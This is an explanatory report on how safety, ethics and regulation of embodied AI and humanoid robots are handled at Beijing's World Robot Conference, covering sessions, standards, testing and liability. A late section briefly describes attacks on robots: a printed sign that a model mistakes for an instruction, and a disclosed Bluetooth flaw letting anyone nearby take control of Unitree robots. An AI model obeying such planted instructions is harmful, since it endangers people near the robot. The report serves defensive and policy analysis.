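# Safety, ethics and governance of embodied AI at the World Robot Conference

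## What the World Robot Conference is and who speaks there

The World Robot Conference (WRC) is a robotics forum, trade exhibition and contest in Beijing. It began in 2015 and has run almost every year since; the 2026 edition, from 19 to 23 August, was the eleventh. It takes place at a convention centre in the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, an industrial zone in the south-east of the city also called Yizhuang or Beijing E-Town. The conference is mostly about engineering and commerce, but its speakers include ministers, scientists, manufacturers and lawyers, some of whom discuss the safety, ethics and regulation of robots.

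The forum consists of speeches and panels. At the exhibition, companies show and sell their machines. In the contest, teams compete with robots, and many of the teams are made up of schoolchildren. All three have grown quickly. In 2024 the exhibition had 169 companies and 27 models of humanoid robot, a roughly human-shaped machine that usually has a head, arms and either legs or a wheeled base. In 2026 it had 373 exhibitors and more than 3,000 products, according to People's Daily Online's *2026 World Robot Conference opens in Beijing, 311 new products unveiled* (2026). The city counted 557,000 visits over the five days, about double the previous year's number, and 17,802 contestants from 26 countries, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026).

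The industry behind the exhibition has grown faster still. A report on humanoid robots released during the 2026 main forum put China's shipments in the first half of that year at more than 40,000 units, or 97 percent of the world total. *Embodied AI* (2026), from the Berlin research institute MERICS, put China's output for all of 2025 at 12,800 humanoids, about 90 percent of the world's. Shipments and output are slightly different measures, and any share depends on what counts as a humanoid. If the WRC figures are roughly right, manufacturers outside China shipped little more than a thousand humanoids in those six months. Safety decisions by Chinese companies and officials will therefore apply to nearly all of these machines.

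### Embodied AI and why a body matters

Embodied AI, which Chinese sources also call embodied intelligence, is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot. The term does not cover most robots now working in Chinese factories, which MERICS describes as fixed, single-purpose machines for jobs such as assembly and sorting. Engineers program these machines' movements in advance, and factories can fence them off.

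In one common design for embodied AI, the vision-language-action model, a neural network takes camera images and an instruction ("put the cup on the shelf") and outputs a movement. Engineers don't specify that movement in advance, so they can't check it beforehand. The robot may also work somewhere without a safety fence, such as a shop or a bedroom.

A person can doubt a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but when a robot's model gives a wrong output, the arm may strike someone, drop a load or crush a hand before anyone can question it. The developer can correct the model afterwards but cannot undo the harm. Switching the robot off is not always safe either, because a two-legged robot that loses power to its motors falls over, possibly onto the person next to it.

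Some of the robots on show in 2026 can handle heavy loads. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *世界机器人大会直击* ("Live from the World Robot Conference"), described a "centaur" robot on wheeled legs, meant for steelworks and oilfields, that can bear up to 350 kilograms. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications*, watched a robot from the company Galbot stack loads of up to 50 kilograms. Liao also saw a lifelike humanoid whose exhibitors proposed it as a companion for the elderly, whom a fall or a hard grip could badly injure.

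The demonstrations at the exhibition are weak evidence about safety, however. MERICS cautions that humanoids in impressive demonstrations seldom act autonomously and instead follow a prepared routine or are steered remotely by a person. A robot controlled in this way does not have to locate bystanders on its own. Some exhibitors claim that their robots can already work autonomously. Galbot told Liao that its S1 robots were already working at the battery maker CATL and at Bosch, planning their own routes and avoiding obstacles. This is the company's own account, but factory use is at least a harder test than a stage demonstration.

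### The hosts, old and new

Five bodies matter for understanding who speaks at the WRC, and their formal roles changed between 2023 and 2024. The table follows the organisers' lists in the World Robot Conference's *Handbook* (2023) and *Handbook* (2024).

| Role | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Beijing Municipal Government; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT); China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) | Chinese Institute of Electronics (CIE); World Robot Cooperation Organization (WRCO) |
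| Organisers | CIE; Beijing's economy and information technology bureau; the development area's administration | – |
| Supporters | 25 international bodies | The same bureau and administration; 26 international bodies |
| Co-organisers | – | Shoucheng Holdings; a robotics company that the development area owns |
| Secretariat | CIE | CIE |

MIIT is the national ministry that makes policy for the robot industry, and it has set up a standardisation committee for humanoid robots. CAST, the national body of scientific societies, can advise and convene meetings but does not regulate. The Beijing government supplies land, money and test sites, and has its own production targets. At the 2026 conference, the development area announced a goal of mass-producing 100,000 embodied robots.

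CIE is a learned society founded in 1962, with about 173,000 individual members. It has run the secretariat throughout, so the people who put the programme together probably changed less than the organisers named on the title page. WRCO is a non-profit, non-governmental organisation of universities, companies and associations from more than ten countries. Its president is the roboticist Qiao Hong and its motto is "robots for good". The World Robot Conference handbook of 2024 dates WRCO's founding to 2022. Beijing Daily's *WRC 2023 Opens in Beijing, Attended by Yin Li and Wan Gang* (2023) reports that CIE and 34 other institutions launched it publicly at the WRC opening a year later.

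The state is still involved in the conference, although no ministry or city government has been a named host since 2023. That year the mayor of Beijing, the minister of industry and the head of CAST's secretariat chaired the organising committee together. CIE's headquarters is an institution directly under MIIT, and CIE is also part of CAST. The programme listed CIE's president, Xu Xiaolan, for a welcome address in both 2023 and 2024, first as vice minister at MIIT and then as president of CIE and former vice minister. The Beijing party secretary, the president of CAST, the minister of industry and the mayor all attended the opening in 2025. That year the organisers promised on the conference website to follow the guiding principles of a letter that President Xi Jinping had sent to the first conference, as well as the instructions of Premier Li Qiang, who visited the exhibition in 2024.

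The formal status of anything the hosts publish did change. A declaration from CIE and WRCO is a statement by a learned society and a non-governmental organisation, whereas one from a ministry and a city government would have been a government document, even if a vague one.

### Four places where governance comes up

The highest-ranking people give the opening speeches, which are usually the least specific. In 2025 CAST's president, Wan Gang, discussed basic research, testing and certification, open-source software, venture capital and computing networks. Wan called only near the end for international cooperation on areas including "safety governance", and for more research and public awareness on AI ethics, according to Beijing Daily's *World Robot Conference 2025 Opens in Beijing* (2025). A year later Xin Guobin, vice minister at MIIT, spoke mostly about growth, judging by Global Times'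 *World Robot Conference opens in Beijing on Wednesday, showcasing real-world uses* (2026). Xin said Chinese robotics companies had earned 165.5 billion yuan in half a year, 24.5 percent more than in the same period of 2025. These speeches indicate what the leadership considers important, but they don't commit a ministry to anything until a plan or a regulation follows.

The main forum is the conference's central programme of keynotes and panels, and its speakers are invited. Gong Ke, a former president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, led a panel there on "global robot development and governance" in both 2023 and 2024. The panellists were mainly heads of engineering and robotics associations, joined in 2024 by the chairman of the robot maker ABB's Chinese business and Hong Kong's secretary for innovation. Their authority comes from their own expertise or office, and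 they cannot make commitments on the conference's behalf. A printed programme shows only that the organisers scheduled a talk, not what the speaker said or whether anyone agreed.

Thematic forums are side sessions on a single subject, and there were 26 of them in 2024. The organisers say on the World Robot Conference website that they publicly invite outside bodies to run these sessions. The 2024 hosts included a venture capital firm, a construction company, a maker of surgical robots and a society for science and technology law, whose forum dealt with AI law and ethics. Any conclusions reached at a forum are the host's rather than the conference's. Forums are occasionally used for more formal business. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, reported that a national working group on the intelligence and information security of robots officially began its work at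 one of the conference's side forums in August 2023. The group is part of China's national standards system and takes its authority from that system, not from the conference.

Finally, the organisers release documents at the opening ceremony, such as the 2025 report on trends in embodied robots and the 2026 initiative on robots "for the positive and for good". These deserve the most attention as statements of the organisers' position, because each is an agreed text endorsed by a named body. For the 2026 initiative, 268 institutions and companies joined CIE and WRCO. Government bodies also use the WRC to publish their plans. In 2024, the head of the development area had a ten-minute slot in the programme to release a three-year action plan for humanoid robots. Such a plan is local government policy, backed by whatever budget and powers the area has, wherever it is released.

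### Does any of it bind anyone?

No trends report or initiative from the WRC legally binds a robot maker. The comparison with laws and technical standards shows what is missing.

Neither CIE nor WRCO has the power to make laws. A law applies to everyone within its scope, including those who objected to it, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. A company that joined the 2026 initiative and then ignored it would risk some embarrassment, but no fine or ban on sales.

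A technical standard turns an aim into a requirement that a laboratory can test, such as the greatest force with which a robot may press on a person's hand, and specifies how to measure it. China has mandatory national standards, which manufacturers must meet by law, and recommended ones, which are voluntary until a contract or regulation refers to them. Societies like CIE may also issue their own voluntary standards, and technical standards are part of CIE's regular work, so the organisers could write a testable requirement. The initiative instead states aims, such as benevolence, that a laboratory cannot measure. The Beijing Municipal Government summarises it as "advocating for positive and benevolent development", openness and shared benefits.

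The documents still have some value. People in CIE, MIIT and the standards committees know one another, and some have held posts in more than one of these bodies, so wording that first appears in a conference document could later appear in a standard, though one would have to show this case by case.

The closest thing to a binding rule in the handbooks is that visitors must not climb the barriers around the exhibits or interact improperly with the machines, and that they bear the consequences if there is an accident.

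### Organisers who also promote

CIE, WRCO and their partners have ties to the robot industry. In 2024 CIE ran an investors' roadshow at the WRC, where ten robotics companies presented themselves to a jury drawn largely from investment firms. The investment arm of Shoucheng Holdings, a co-organiser that year, had set up a 10-billion-yuan fund for Beijing's robot industry with a state-owned asset manager. In their brochure, *World Robot Conference* (2025), the organisers offer to match Chinese companies with foreign ones. The 2026 edition added a Procurement Day, announced in the Beijing Municipal Government's *World Robot Conference 2026 to Start on August 19* (2026), and a programme that will select 1,000 settings a year for free robot trials.

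This is not improper, and trade fairs everywhere work in a similar way, but it limits how far one can rely on what the organisers publish. Their numbers are best taken as orders of magnitude. For the 2025 edition, the brochure gives total attendance since 2015 as over 1.8 million, while the World Robot Conference website gives 1.3 million. The shipment figures for 2026 come from a report launched at an event that exists to promote the product, although the independent estimate for 2025 supports the same general conclusion.

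Statements about safety and ethics are more believable when they go against the speaker's interest. A manufacturer loses nothing by calling for robots that benefit humanity, and doing so may help sales. Admitting that humanoids fail at some task, or that nobody yet knows how to test them, goes against the interest of everyone on the stage. If accidents hardly come up at the WRC, that isn't evidence that they are rare, because neither the companies selling the robots nor the city hoping to build 100,000 of them has much reason to raise the subject.

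## The law and ethics sessions of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024 the organisers gave law, ethics and governance about an hour of the main forum each year, plus one or two side sessions. The handbook of the World Robot Conference (2022) already lists a forum called "New intelligence, new law, new life". It also lists a video talk on taking responsibility for robots and AI, given by Raja Chatila, a roboticist who chaired an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE.

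The table below shows how many talks and panels in the 2023 and 2024 World Robot Conference handbooks have titles that mention law, ethics or governance. The totals for talks and panels exclude welcome addresses and launches of reports and plans.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Talks and panels in the main forum | 42 | 46 |
| On law, ethics or governance | 2 | 2 |
| Length of the main forum, in minutes | 1,050 | 1,125 |
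| On law, ethics or governance | 70 | 65 |
| Thematic forums | 28 | 26 |
| On law, ethics or governance | 1 | 1, or 2 with "Robots for good" |

By this measure the subject took up 6 to 7 percent of the main forum's time and 4 to 8 percent of the thematic forums. Counting titles is crude because a speaker on logistics may well spend ten minutes on accidents. The count also leaves out the forums on standards and testing, and single talks in other forums. A 2023 forum on the future of work, for instance, had a 20-minute talk called "AI and ethics: universal and particular". In 2024 a forum on medical robots set aside 15 minutes for the robots' ethical and regulatory framework, though the handbook lists the speaker only as "a well-known expert".

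The share would still be small with these additions. In 2024 the venture capital forum ran from 08:55 to 17:30, while the AI law and ethics forum ran for just under four hours on the conference's closing afternoon.

Wan Gang, the CAST president who would call for "safety governance" a year later, attended the 2024 opening ceremony and helped press the start button. He is not among the four speakers listed in Beijing Daily's *World Robot Conference 2024 Opens in Beijing* (2024). The listed speakers were Xin Guobin of MIIT, a vice mayor of Beijing, the president of the International Federation of Robotics and a professor from Munich.

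### Gong Ke's panels

The panel "Global robot development and governance" took place late on the first morning of the main forum in both years. Its chair, Gong Ke, is an electronics engineer who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy. Gong has also run two Chinese universities and served on the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board.

In 2023 the panel had 50 minutes and four members:

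- Qiao Hong, president of WRCO
- José Vieira, president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations
- Zvi Shiller, president of the Israeli Robotics Association
- Chee-Fai Tan, president of the ASEAN Federation of Smart Industry

In 2024 it had 45 minutes and five members, of whom only Chee-Fai Tan had sat on it before:

- Gu Chunyuan, chairman of ABB (China)
- Seng Chuan Tan, president-elect of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations
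- Chee-Fai Tan
- Bikash Gurung, president of the Robotics Association of Nepal
- Sun Dong, Hong Kong's secretary for innovation, technology and industry

Each member therefore had at most about ten minutes. The panels included members from countries that buy robots as well as countries that make them, but neither had a lawyer, an insurer, a product safety regulator or anyone speaking for the people who work beside robots. Sun was the only serving government official, and is a roboticist by training.

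Engineers can say a lot about which risks are technically avoidable, but nobody on these panels had the job of saying who should pay for the remaining ones. Neither handbook lists a statement or recommendation for the panel to adopt.

### Zhang Ping's two talks

Zhang Ping, a law professor at Peking University, was the only legal scholar to give a main forum talk in either year. She had 20 minutes each time, for "Breakthrough innovation in generative AI needs good law and good governance" on 19 August 2023 and "The basic questions of AI ethics governance" on 23 August 2024.

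The handbooks contain no abstract for either talk, and the titles could fit very different arguments. "Good law and good governance" is a stock phrase in Chinese legal writing that advocates of either stricter or looser rules for AI companies could use. "Ethics governance" can mean review boards, company codes or legal duties.

According to the 2023 World Robot Conference handbook, she works on intellectual property, internet law and the protection of personal information, and has written books on open-source software and on patents in technical standards. She has also taken part in national research projects on internet legislation and the legal governance of data markets. The handbook biography does not mention robots. By 2024 the programme also listed her as director of Peking University's centre for AI safety and governance.

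China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023, four days before her first talk. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video and similar content for the public. A talking robot may fall under them because it generates speech, but they don't limit the force its arm can apply.

The trial measures on ethics review in science and technology followed in December 2023. They require an additional expert review for the development of highly autonomous decision systems in settings with safety or health risks. A humanoid for the home could plausibly be such a system. But the review happens during development and does not settle who pays after an accident.

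### From chatbots to humanoids

The China Society for Science and Technology Law and its committee on AI law organised the two thematic forums on law. Zhang, the society's executive vice president, chaired both. The programmes list four presentations by her in two years, including her main forum talks, so the legal discussion at the WRC depended heavily on her and her society.

The 2023 forum was subtitled "Promoting positive interaction between robots and the law", but neither of its two working sessions had robots in its title. A 100-minute session covered the regulation of AI-generated content. Its speakers included a judge from the Beijing Internet Court, a vice president of the search company Baidu and a research manager from the speech technology company iFlytek. A 110-minute session covered cases in legal technology, and its participants included the founder of a legal database and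 an in-house lawyer from a games company.

The organisers also scheduled Zhang to release interim findings on how several kinds of institution could jointly govern AI-generated content. The 2023 World Robot Conference handbook does not describe the findings.

A year later the programme was much closer to embodied AI. The 2024 forum, "New intelligence, new development, new governance", took place on 25 August, with Peking University's AI institute in Wuhan as co-organiser. Zhang opened with half an hour on "Basic reflections on AI legislation", for which the handbook again gives only a title. Three roundtables of an hour each followed:

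- the social disputes set off by robotaxis, and how ethics and law should deal with them
- the ethical and legal risks of humanoid robots, and their governance
- the ethical puzzles, practical difficulties and prospects of AI in legal work

The second is the only session in either handbook with a title about the legal risks of humanoids. Its moderator was Yang Jun, a chief scientist at the state-owned electronics group CETC, which had a stand at the exhibition for its robot joints and four-legged robots. The 2024 World Robot Conference handbook names no other speakers for the roundtables, listing only "all participants". It includes a ten-minute closing summary but no declaration, report or draft rule.

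The robot makers had appeared in the main hall the day before, 24 August, when the main forum held two afternoon panels on humanoids, lasting 55 and 90 minutes. All nine members of the second panel were founders or managers of companies. Some may have stayed for the lawyers' hour on Sunday, but the organisers did not put a robot maker and a legal scholar on the same panel in either year. A lawyer on the main stage could have asked the companies directly who would pay if one of their machines hurt someone.

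### "Robots for good"

WRCO ran its own forum, "Robots for good: the second international forum on sustainable development and cooperation in robotics", on the afternoon of 22 August 2024. Qiao Hong chaired it, and the first two hours were a working meeting on international cooperation. After a break, Qiao had five minutes to introduce WRCO and its plans, and four guests had 15 minutes each. They were the heads or deputy heads of the International Federation of Robotics, the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, the European robotics association and the Korean one. The programme lists each of these talks only as "keynote speech", with no title.

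Unlike the law forum, this one had two formal results on its agenda. The first was a ceremony to award a certificate under ISO 37301:2021, an international standard for compliance management. The standard sets out how an organisation should identify its legal and other obligations, assign responsibility for them and check that it meets them. Such a certificate can indicate orderly management, but it does not certify any robot. The second was the signing of a memorandum of cooperation. The 2024 World Robot Conference handbook does not give the memorandum's parties or contents.

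The agenda is mostly about cooperation between associations, so whether this counts as a session on ethics depends on how much weight one gives its name. WRCO would use the name again for the 2026 initiative.

### A guest hurt by a home robot

The 2024 roundtable on humanoids had no published list of cases. The case below is invented, and the law in it comes from outside the WRC, but anyone discussing humanoids and liability has to deal with a similar case.

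A family buys a humanoid robot to help in the kitchen. One company built it, and another supplied the AI model that controls its arms. If the robot gets stuck, an employee of a service company can steer it over the internet. One evening the robot swings round with a heavy pan and breaks a guest's wrist.

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, has no special regime for robots, so the guest must rely on its general rules on negligence and defective products. The owner is the most obvious person to sue, but under article 1165 is normally liable only if at fault, for example for ignoring a warning, switching off a speed limit or refusing a safety update. Article 1245, by contrast, makes the keeper of an animal liable without proof of carelessness, unless the victim caused the injury deliberately or through gross negligence. A guest bitten by the family's dog therefore has a stronger claim against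 the family than one hit by its robot.

If the remote operator steered carelessly, the service company pays, because Article 1191 makes employers liable for harm that their staff cause in the course of their work. But it is hard to prove who was in control. The operator may have let go of the controls a second before the accident, or a slow connection may have delayed the command to stop. Only the robot's log can settle this, and the guest does not have it. If the company refuses to hand over the log, a court can hold the refusal against it, but that is little help if the robot was not designed to keep one. A legal duty to record who or what was controlling the robot would help the guest more than most statements of principle.

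The guest has a better chance with a claim against the maker. Under article 1202, the maker is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every care, and article 1203 lets the guest claim from the seller instead. The guest does not need to have bought anything. If the fault lay in the AI model, the maker still has to compensate the guest and can then try to recover the money from the model's supplier.

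Suing the supplier directly is harder. Product liability covers "products", and Chinese lawyers disagree about whether software alone counts as one. If it does not, the guest must prove that the supplier was careless, which means finding out how the supplier trained and tested the model.

The maker also has defences. The Product Quality Law, in its 2018 version, frees producers from liability if they can prove that the defect did not exist when they put the product on the market, or that the science of the time could not have detected it. Legislators wrote these rules for goods that stay the same after the sale, but a robot's model may change every month. If an update caused the accident, the maker could argue that the robot had no defect when it was sold, and the guest could reply that the maker had put the update on the market too. The Civil Code does require producers who discover a defect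 after the sale to warn customers or recall the product, and it makes them liable for any further harm if they fail to do so.

The guest first has to show that the robot was defective. The Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or property, or as a failure to meet the national or industry safety standards for the product, where these exist. A standard that set a maximum speed or force for robots working near people would make the guest's case fairly simple. Without one, the guest would need experts to persuade a judge that a machine that moves correctly almost every time is still unreasonably dangerous.

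## The 2025 trends report and the problem of testing robots for safety

A court can judge whether a robot meets a safety standard only if someone has worked out how to test for safety. The WRC's organisers named developing such tests as a task in August 2025, when Qiao Hong, the president of WRCO, released "10 Trends of Embodied Intelligent Robots" at the opening ceremony. The version on the World Robot Conference website gives each trend a short paragraph and combines forecasts with a research agenda. Eight of the ten trends are about making robots more capable or easier to develop, through means such as better simulators and larger datasets. Safety comes up in the eighth and tenth trends.

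Trend 10 is a "safety assessment framework and ethical norms" for embodied robots. Developers are to establish both through "behavior norm verification, decision interpretability analysis, and data security research", so that robots make reliable decisions and behave safely in complex, open environments. The Chinese version adds that only then can the robots move into service industries.

Trend 8 covers swarms of robots and their work with people. It pairs safety with robots' "ability to empathize with humans", which should help them enter society or, in the Chinese version, become people's friends. In engineering terms, empathy would mean reading a face or voice and adapting to it, such as by slowing down when someone looks frightened. That could make a robot safer, but safety and empathy need separate tests, because a frail person may well lean on a robot with a kind voice without knowing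 whether it can bear their weight.

### What the three methods would involve

The trends report only names its three methods. The tests below are examples of what each could mean in a laboratory.

To verify a robot's behaviour against norms, testers write a rule that instruments can check and then try to make the robot break it. For example, a humanoid might be required to move no faster than 0.5 metres per second near people. The tester first has to decide what counts as near, say one metre. The robot then carries a tray across a room while a dummy on a rail slides into its path, and cameras record distance and speed. The tester repeats the run with the dummy crouching, in dark clothes or behind a glass door, and any run in which the robot exceeds the limit near the dummy is a failure. Engineers can also put a simple speed limiter between the AI model and the motors. The limiter is far easier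 to check than a large neural network, but it still depends on the robot detecting the person.

Analysing whether a robot's decisions can be explained means finding out which information led it to act. Suppose someone asks for a drink, and the robot brings a bottle of water instead of the drain cleaner beside it. The tester swaps the two bottles and asks again. If the robot reaches for the same place and takes the drain cleaner, it was not reading the labels, and its first success was luck. Asking the robot for its reasons is a weaker test, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that did not affect what the robot did.

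Data security covers both the data a robot records and the commands it accepts. A tester with a laptop on the same wireless network could try to watch the robot's camera feed, send it a false command to raise an arm, and install altered software. The robot passes if it blocks and logs all three attempts.

The trends report does not give a laboratory enough detail to run these tests. It specifies no speed, force or error rate that a robot must meet, no test procedure and no deadline, and it names no body to check robots or keep failed ones off the market. The ethical norms are even vaguer. All three methods are technical, and they cannot determine whether a care robot should tell the family that a patient has started drinking. Someone has to decide that before a tester can check whether the robot behaves correctly.

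### What Beijing promised and what it built

At the ceremony, CAST's president, Wan Gang, called for a better system of robot standards and stronger testing and certification, according to Beijing Daily. Certification is an outside body's statement that a product meets a standard, so it requires both a standard and a test. Wan presented this largely as industrial policy, part of turning "usable" products into "user-friendly" ones. The areas for international cooperation included standards and safety governance. Wan closed by calling for public awareness of AI ethics, which has a practical use because it is harder to sell a badly tested robot to a family that knows what to ask.

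Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, promised a pilot-scale platform for testing and verifying humanoids, and also the first national-level one.

Within six months, on 29 January 2026, the city opened a pilot-scale platform, meant for the stage between a laboratory prototype and mass production. It belongs to the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics and mainly manufactures robots in small batches. Guo (2026), in *Capital accelerates humanoid robot mass production*, puts its capacity at up to 5,000 robots a year. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes tests of one to three hours for each part and a two-hour endurance run for the finished robot. The endurance run can show that a robot keeps working, but it doesn't test how the robot reacts if, for example, a child grabs its leg.

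The national-level site seems to have gone to Hangzhou instead. Researchers at a think tank under MIIT, writing in China Electronics News (2026), say the city has the only national-level pilot base for embodied AI, with more than 140 robots and over 40 practice settings. They also found that some pilot platforms only offer training for a particular setting and cannot run standardised tests. Checks on data security are weak, and companies struggle to reuse test results from one region in another. This criticism comes from inside the ministry's system, which makes it more credible than the launch announcements.

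Xiong Youjun, who runs the Beijing centre, made a similar concession at the main forum on 21 August 2026. Xiong said the industry should hurry to complete its standards, including those for the safety of whole robots (Yang, He and Wu, 2026, *2026世界机器人大会 专题*, "World Robot Conference 2026 special").

In June 2026 the development area launched a platform that can give each humanoid a unique identity from manufacture to scrapping (Beijing Municipal Government, *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*, 2026). By August it covered more than 28,000 robots, according to China Electronics News. The platform could help after an accident, and it would make liability easier to settle if it also recorded which software each robot was running.

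### Four failures a day

On 20 August 2026, Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, told the main forum that robots are still far from dependable. *2026世界机器人大会 专题* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports him saying that many AI models complete their task almost 100 percent of the time when they have enough data and training for a fixed setting. When the object or the surroundings change, the success rate falls steeply. The robots lack what engineers call generalisation, the ability to do a task with objects or in places they were not trained on.

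Wang Xingxing traced the problem to a poor match between the models and the robots' bodies. A chatbot works only with digital text, whereas a robot picks up small errors each time it senses or moves. It may misplace an object by a few millimetres or centimetres, and a few centimetres can leave a kettle on the edge of a table. Zheng and Yang, reporting the same talk, add that robots cannot yet use touch to correct these final errors in placement.

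This was awkward for a manufacturer to say the day after Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai. It also suited the company, since nearly half the money raised is meant for AI models. But Wang Xingxing had said much the same a year earlier. China Daily's *Robot manufacturers shift focus to greater intelligence* (2025) reported his view that hardware was generally good enough and AI was not. Unitree has also held back from widely releasing its robots for tidying meeting rooms, because they are too slow and generalise too poorly.

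Wang Xingxing would count it as a breakthrough if a robot could do about 80 percent of everyday tasks in any unfamiliar home from spoken instructions. That might take two or three years, or as many as ten. Wang He, chief technology officer of Galbot, set a similar target of 70 to 80 percent success without task-specific training, and expects the industry to reach it in 2028.

If a family gives such a robot 20 chores a day, an 80 percent success rate means 4 failures a day, or 1,460 a year. One day's failures might be a sock left under the bed, a plate in the wrong cupboard, a glass dropped on the kitchen floor and a pan left on a lit hob. The success rate counts all four equally, so it doesn't measure how many failures could hurt someone. A robot that gives up on eight chores and asks for help is safer than one that fails at a single chore by pouring boiling water past the cup.

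The figure can also mean either that a robot does 16 of 20 chores dependably and declines the other 4, or that it attempts all 20 with a one-in-five chance of failing at each. A family would soon learn what not to ask of the first robot, but couldn't predict which chores the second would get wrong on a given day. Wang Xingxing's wording is closer to the first meaning, and Wang He's is closer to the second.

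Dangerous failures should be rarer, so their rate takes much longer to measure. Suppose a regulator wants to be confident that fewer than 1 chore in 10,000 ends dangerously. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a tester watches *n* chores and sees no dangerous failure, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. The tester therefore needs to see 30,000 chores without a dangerous failure. At 20 chores a day per robot, this would take one robot about four years, or 100 robots 15 days. Strictly speaking, the count should start again after a major update to the AI model.

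Even that rate may not be good enough. Chinese companies shipped about 18,500 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Morgan Stanley figures in the China Securities Journal. That is less than half the figure released at the WRC. If each of the 18,500 robots did 20 chores a day, a rate of 1 dangerous failure in 10,000 chores would mean 37 such failures daily.

Robots can do much better at work they have practised. Gao Jiyang, the founder of the robot maker Galaxea, told the forum that dozens of machines learning together by trial and error can raise success at a task to 99.9 percent. For the family, that would mean about seven failures a year. But people stop watching a machine that nearly always works, so some of those failures would happen when nobody is ready to step in.

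Simulation is the cheapest way to run tens of thousands of trials. Yang and colleagues report that Zhang Jianzhong, head of the chip maker Moore Threads, argued at the forum that work with real robots is costly, wears out equipment and is hard to repeat exactly. His point is fair, although his company sells chips for simulation. However, the small errors Wang Xingxing described arise in real joints and sensors, which a simulator only approximates. A robot that fails in simulation probably needs more work, but one that passes still needs physical testing.

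### Training data and attacks

Several people at the 2026 conference blamed weak generalisation on a shortage of training data. Cao Peng, president of the retailer JD.com's cloud business, said that the industry has around 100,000 usable hours and needs something like ten million. An executive of the motion-capture company Noitom also told Zheng and Yang that the industry was short by two orders of magnitude. Both companies have an interest in the claim, since Noitom's business is capturing movement and JD has more than 3,600 warehouses where robots could gather data. The estimate is therefore best treated as rough.

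More hours of training data will not automatically make robots safer. According to China Electronics News, quite a few companies now want the data to include failures, faults and unexpected knocks, which they think can be more valuable than successes. A robot trained only on recordings of people picking up cups properly has no example of what to do when a cup slips. Developers also often cannot reuse one device's recordings on another because the formats differ. Ma (2026) reported in *Nation sets standards to propel humanoid robot industry toward mass production* that MIIT's standards committee set up a working group on data in July 2026.

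The search for data also creates a privacy problem. The MIIT think tank's researchers object to the duplicated cost when companies separately record the same care tasks, such as feeding elderly people and helping them out of bed. The people being recorded might object to the loss of privacy, and a robot in their home could keep recording for years.

The subjects listed for one side event in 2026 included the attack and defence of physical AI, a term that largely overlaps with embodied AI. An attacker can get in through the network or through the robot's cameras, for example with a printed sign that the model mistakes for an instruction. Network attacks are already practical. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several models of Unitree robot, including humanoids. The flaw let anyone within radio range take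 full control of a robot and use it to infect others nearby.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

China now has national standards for humanoid robots that include figures for some of what the trends report left open. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) reported in April 2025, four months before Qiao's presentation, that the standards had been approved for development. The market regulator approved the first six in October 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general requirements, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, manipulation and simulation platforms for testing, according to Anhuinews' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026).

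E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing humanoid centre, explained the main figures to Beijing Daily in November:

| What the standards measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Speed near people | at most 0.5 m/s (suggested) |
| Walking speed on flat ground, without a load | at least 1 m/s |
| Success in grasping rigid objects with one arm | at least 90% |
| Success in grasping soft or fragile objects | at least 85% |
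| Accuracy in extracting and combining information | at least 95% |
| Weight the robot can move | at least 15 kg (suggested) |
| Updates on its own joints and posture | at least 200 per second |

Most of these figures measure how well a robot works rather than whether it is safe to stand next to. A humanoid could fail to grasp one in seven fragile objects and still comply. E Lei said the figures were minimums.

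The speed limit protects bystanders most directly, but it does little to reduce the danger from falls. A 70-kilogram robot walking at 0.5 metres per second has about 9 joules of kinetic energy. If the same robot topples and its centre of mass drops 70 centimetres, the fall releases nearly 500 joules.

All six standards are voluntary, and the limit is only a suggestion, although Beijing Daily describes it as a safety red line. The regulator published the standards in a batch of 515 documents. CCTV News reported that the mandatory standards in that batch included ones for pressure cookers, motorcycle batteries and fire safety.

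The test methods are further behind. Securities Times reported that drafting of seven national standards for testing humanoids began only on 13 August 2026, at a meeting in Wuhan. The first set of six standards took about 18 months from drafting approval to publication. At that pace, the test methods would be published in early 2028, well after the figures they are supposed to check. The standard on simulation platforms fills part of the gap.

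Two days after the 2026 WRC closed, MIIT released a draft guideline for comment that proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would go beyond performance to include ethical requirements and assessments of social impact. This is the closest thing so far to the framework in Trend 10, and MIIT can press companies to use it.

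Robot makers play a large part in writing these standards. Wang Xingxing is a vice-chair of MIIT's standards committee, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), and Daimon Robotics helped draft six national standards for humanoid robots, according to Gasgoo (2026). Manufacturers know best what their machines can do, but they also have an interest in limits those machines can already meet.

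An IEEE study group (2025) pointed out that most existing international standards assume a robot is fixed in place or stable when standing still. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting safety requirements for robots that need power to keep their balance. The text had reached the committee draft stage by mid-2026, and Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes a three-year timeline from July 2025. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover a legged robot in a home kitchen.

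An older ISO standard on personal care robots applies to homes and is now under revision. The proposed text sets no limits and offers no test methods, which the South Korean policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticises in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026).

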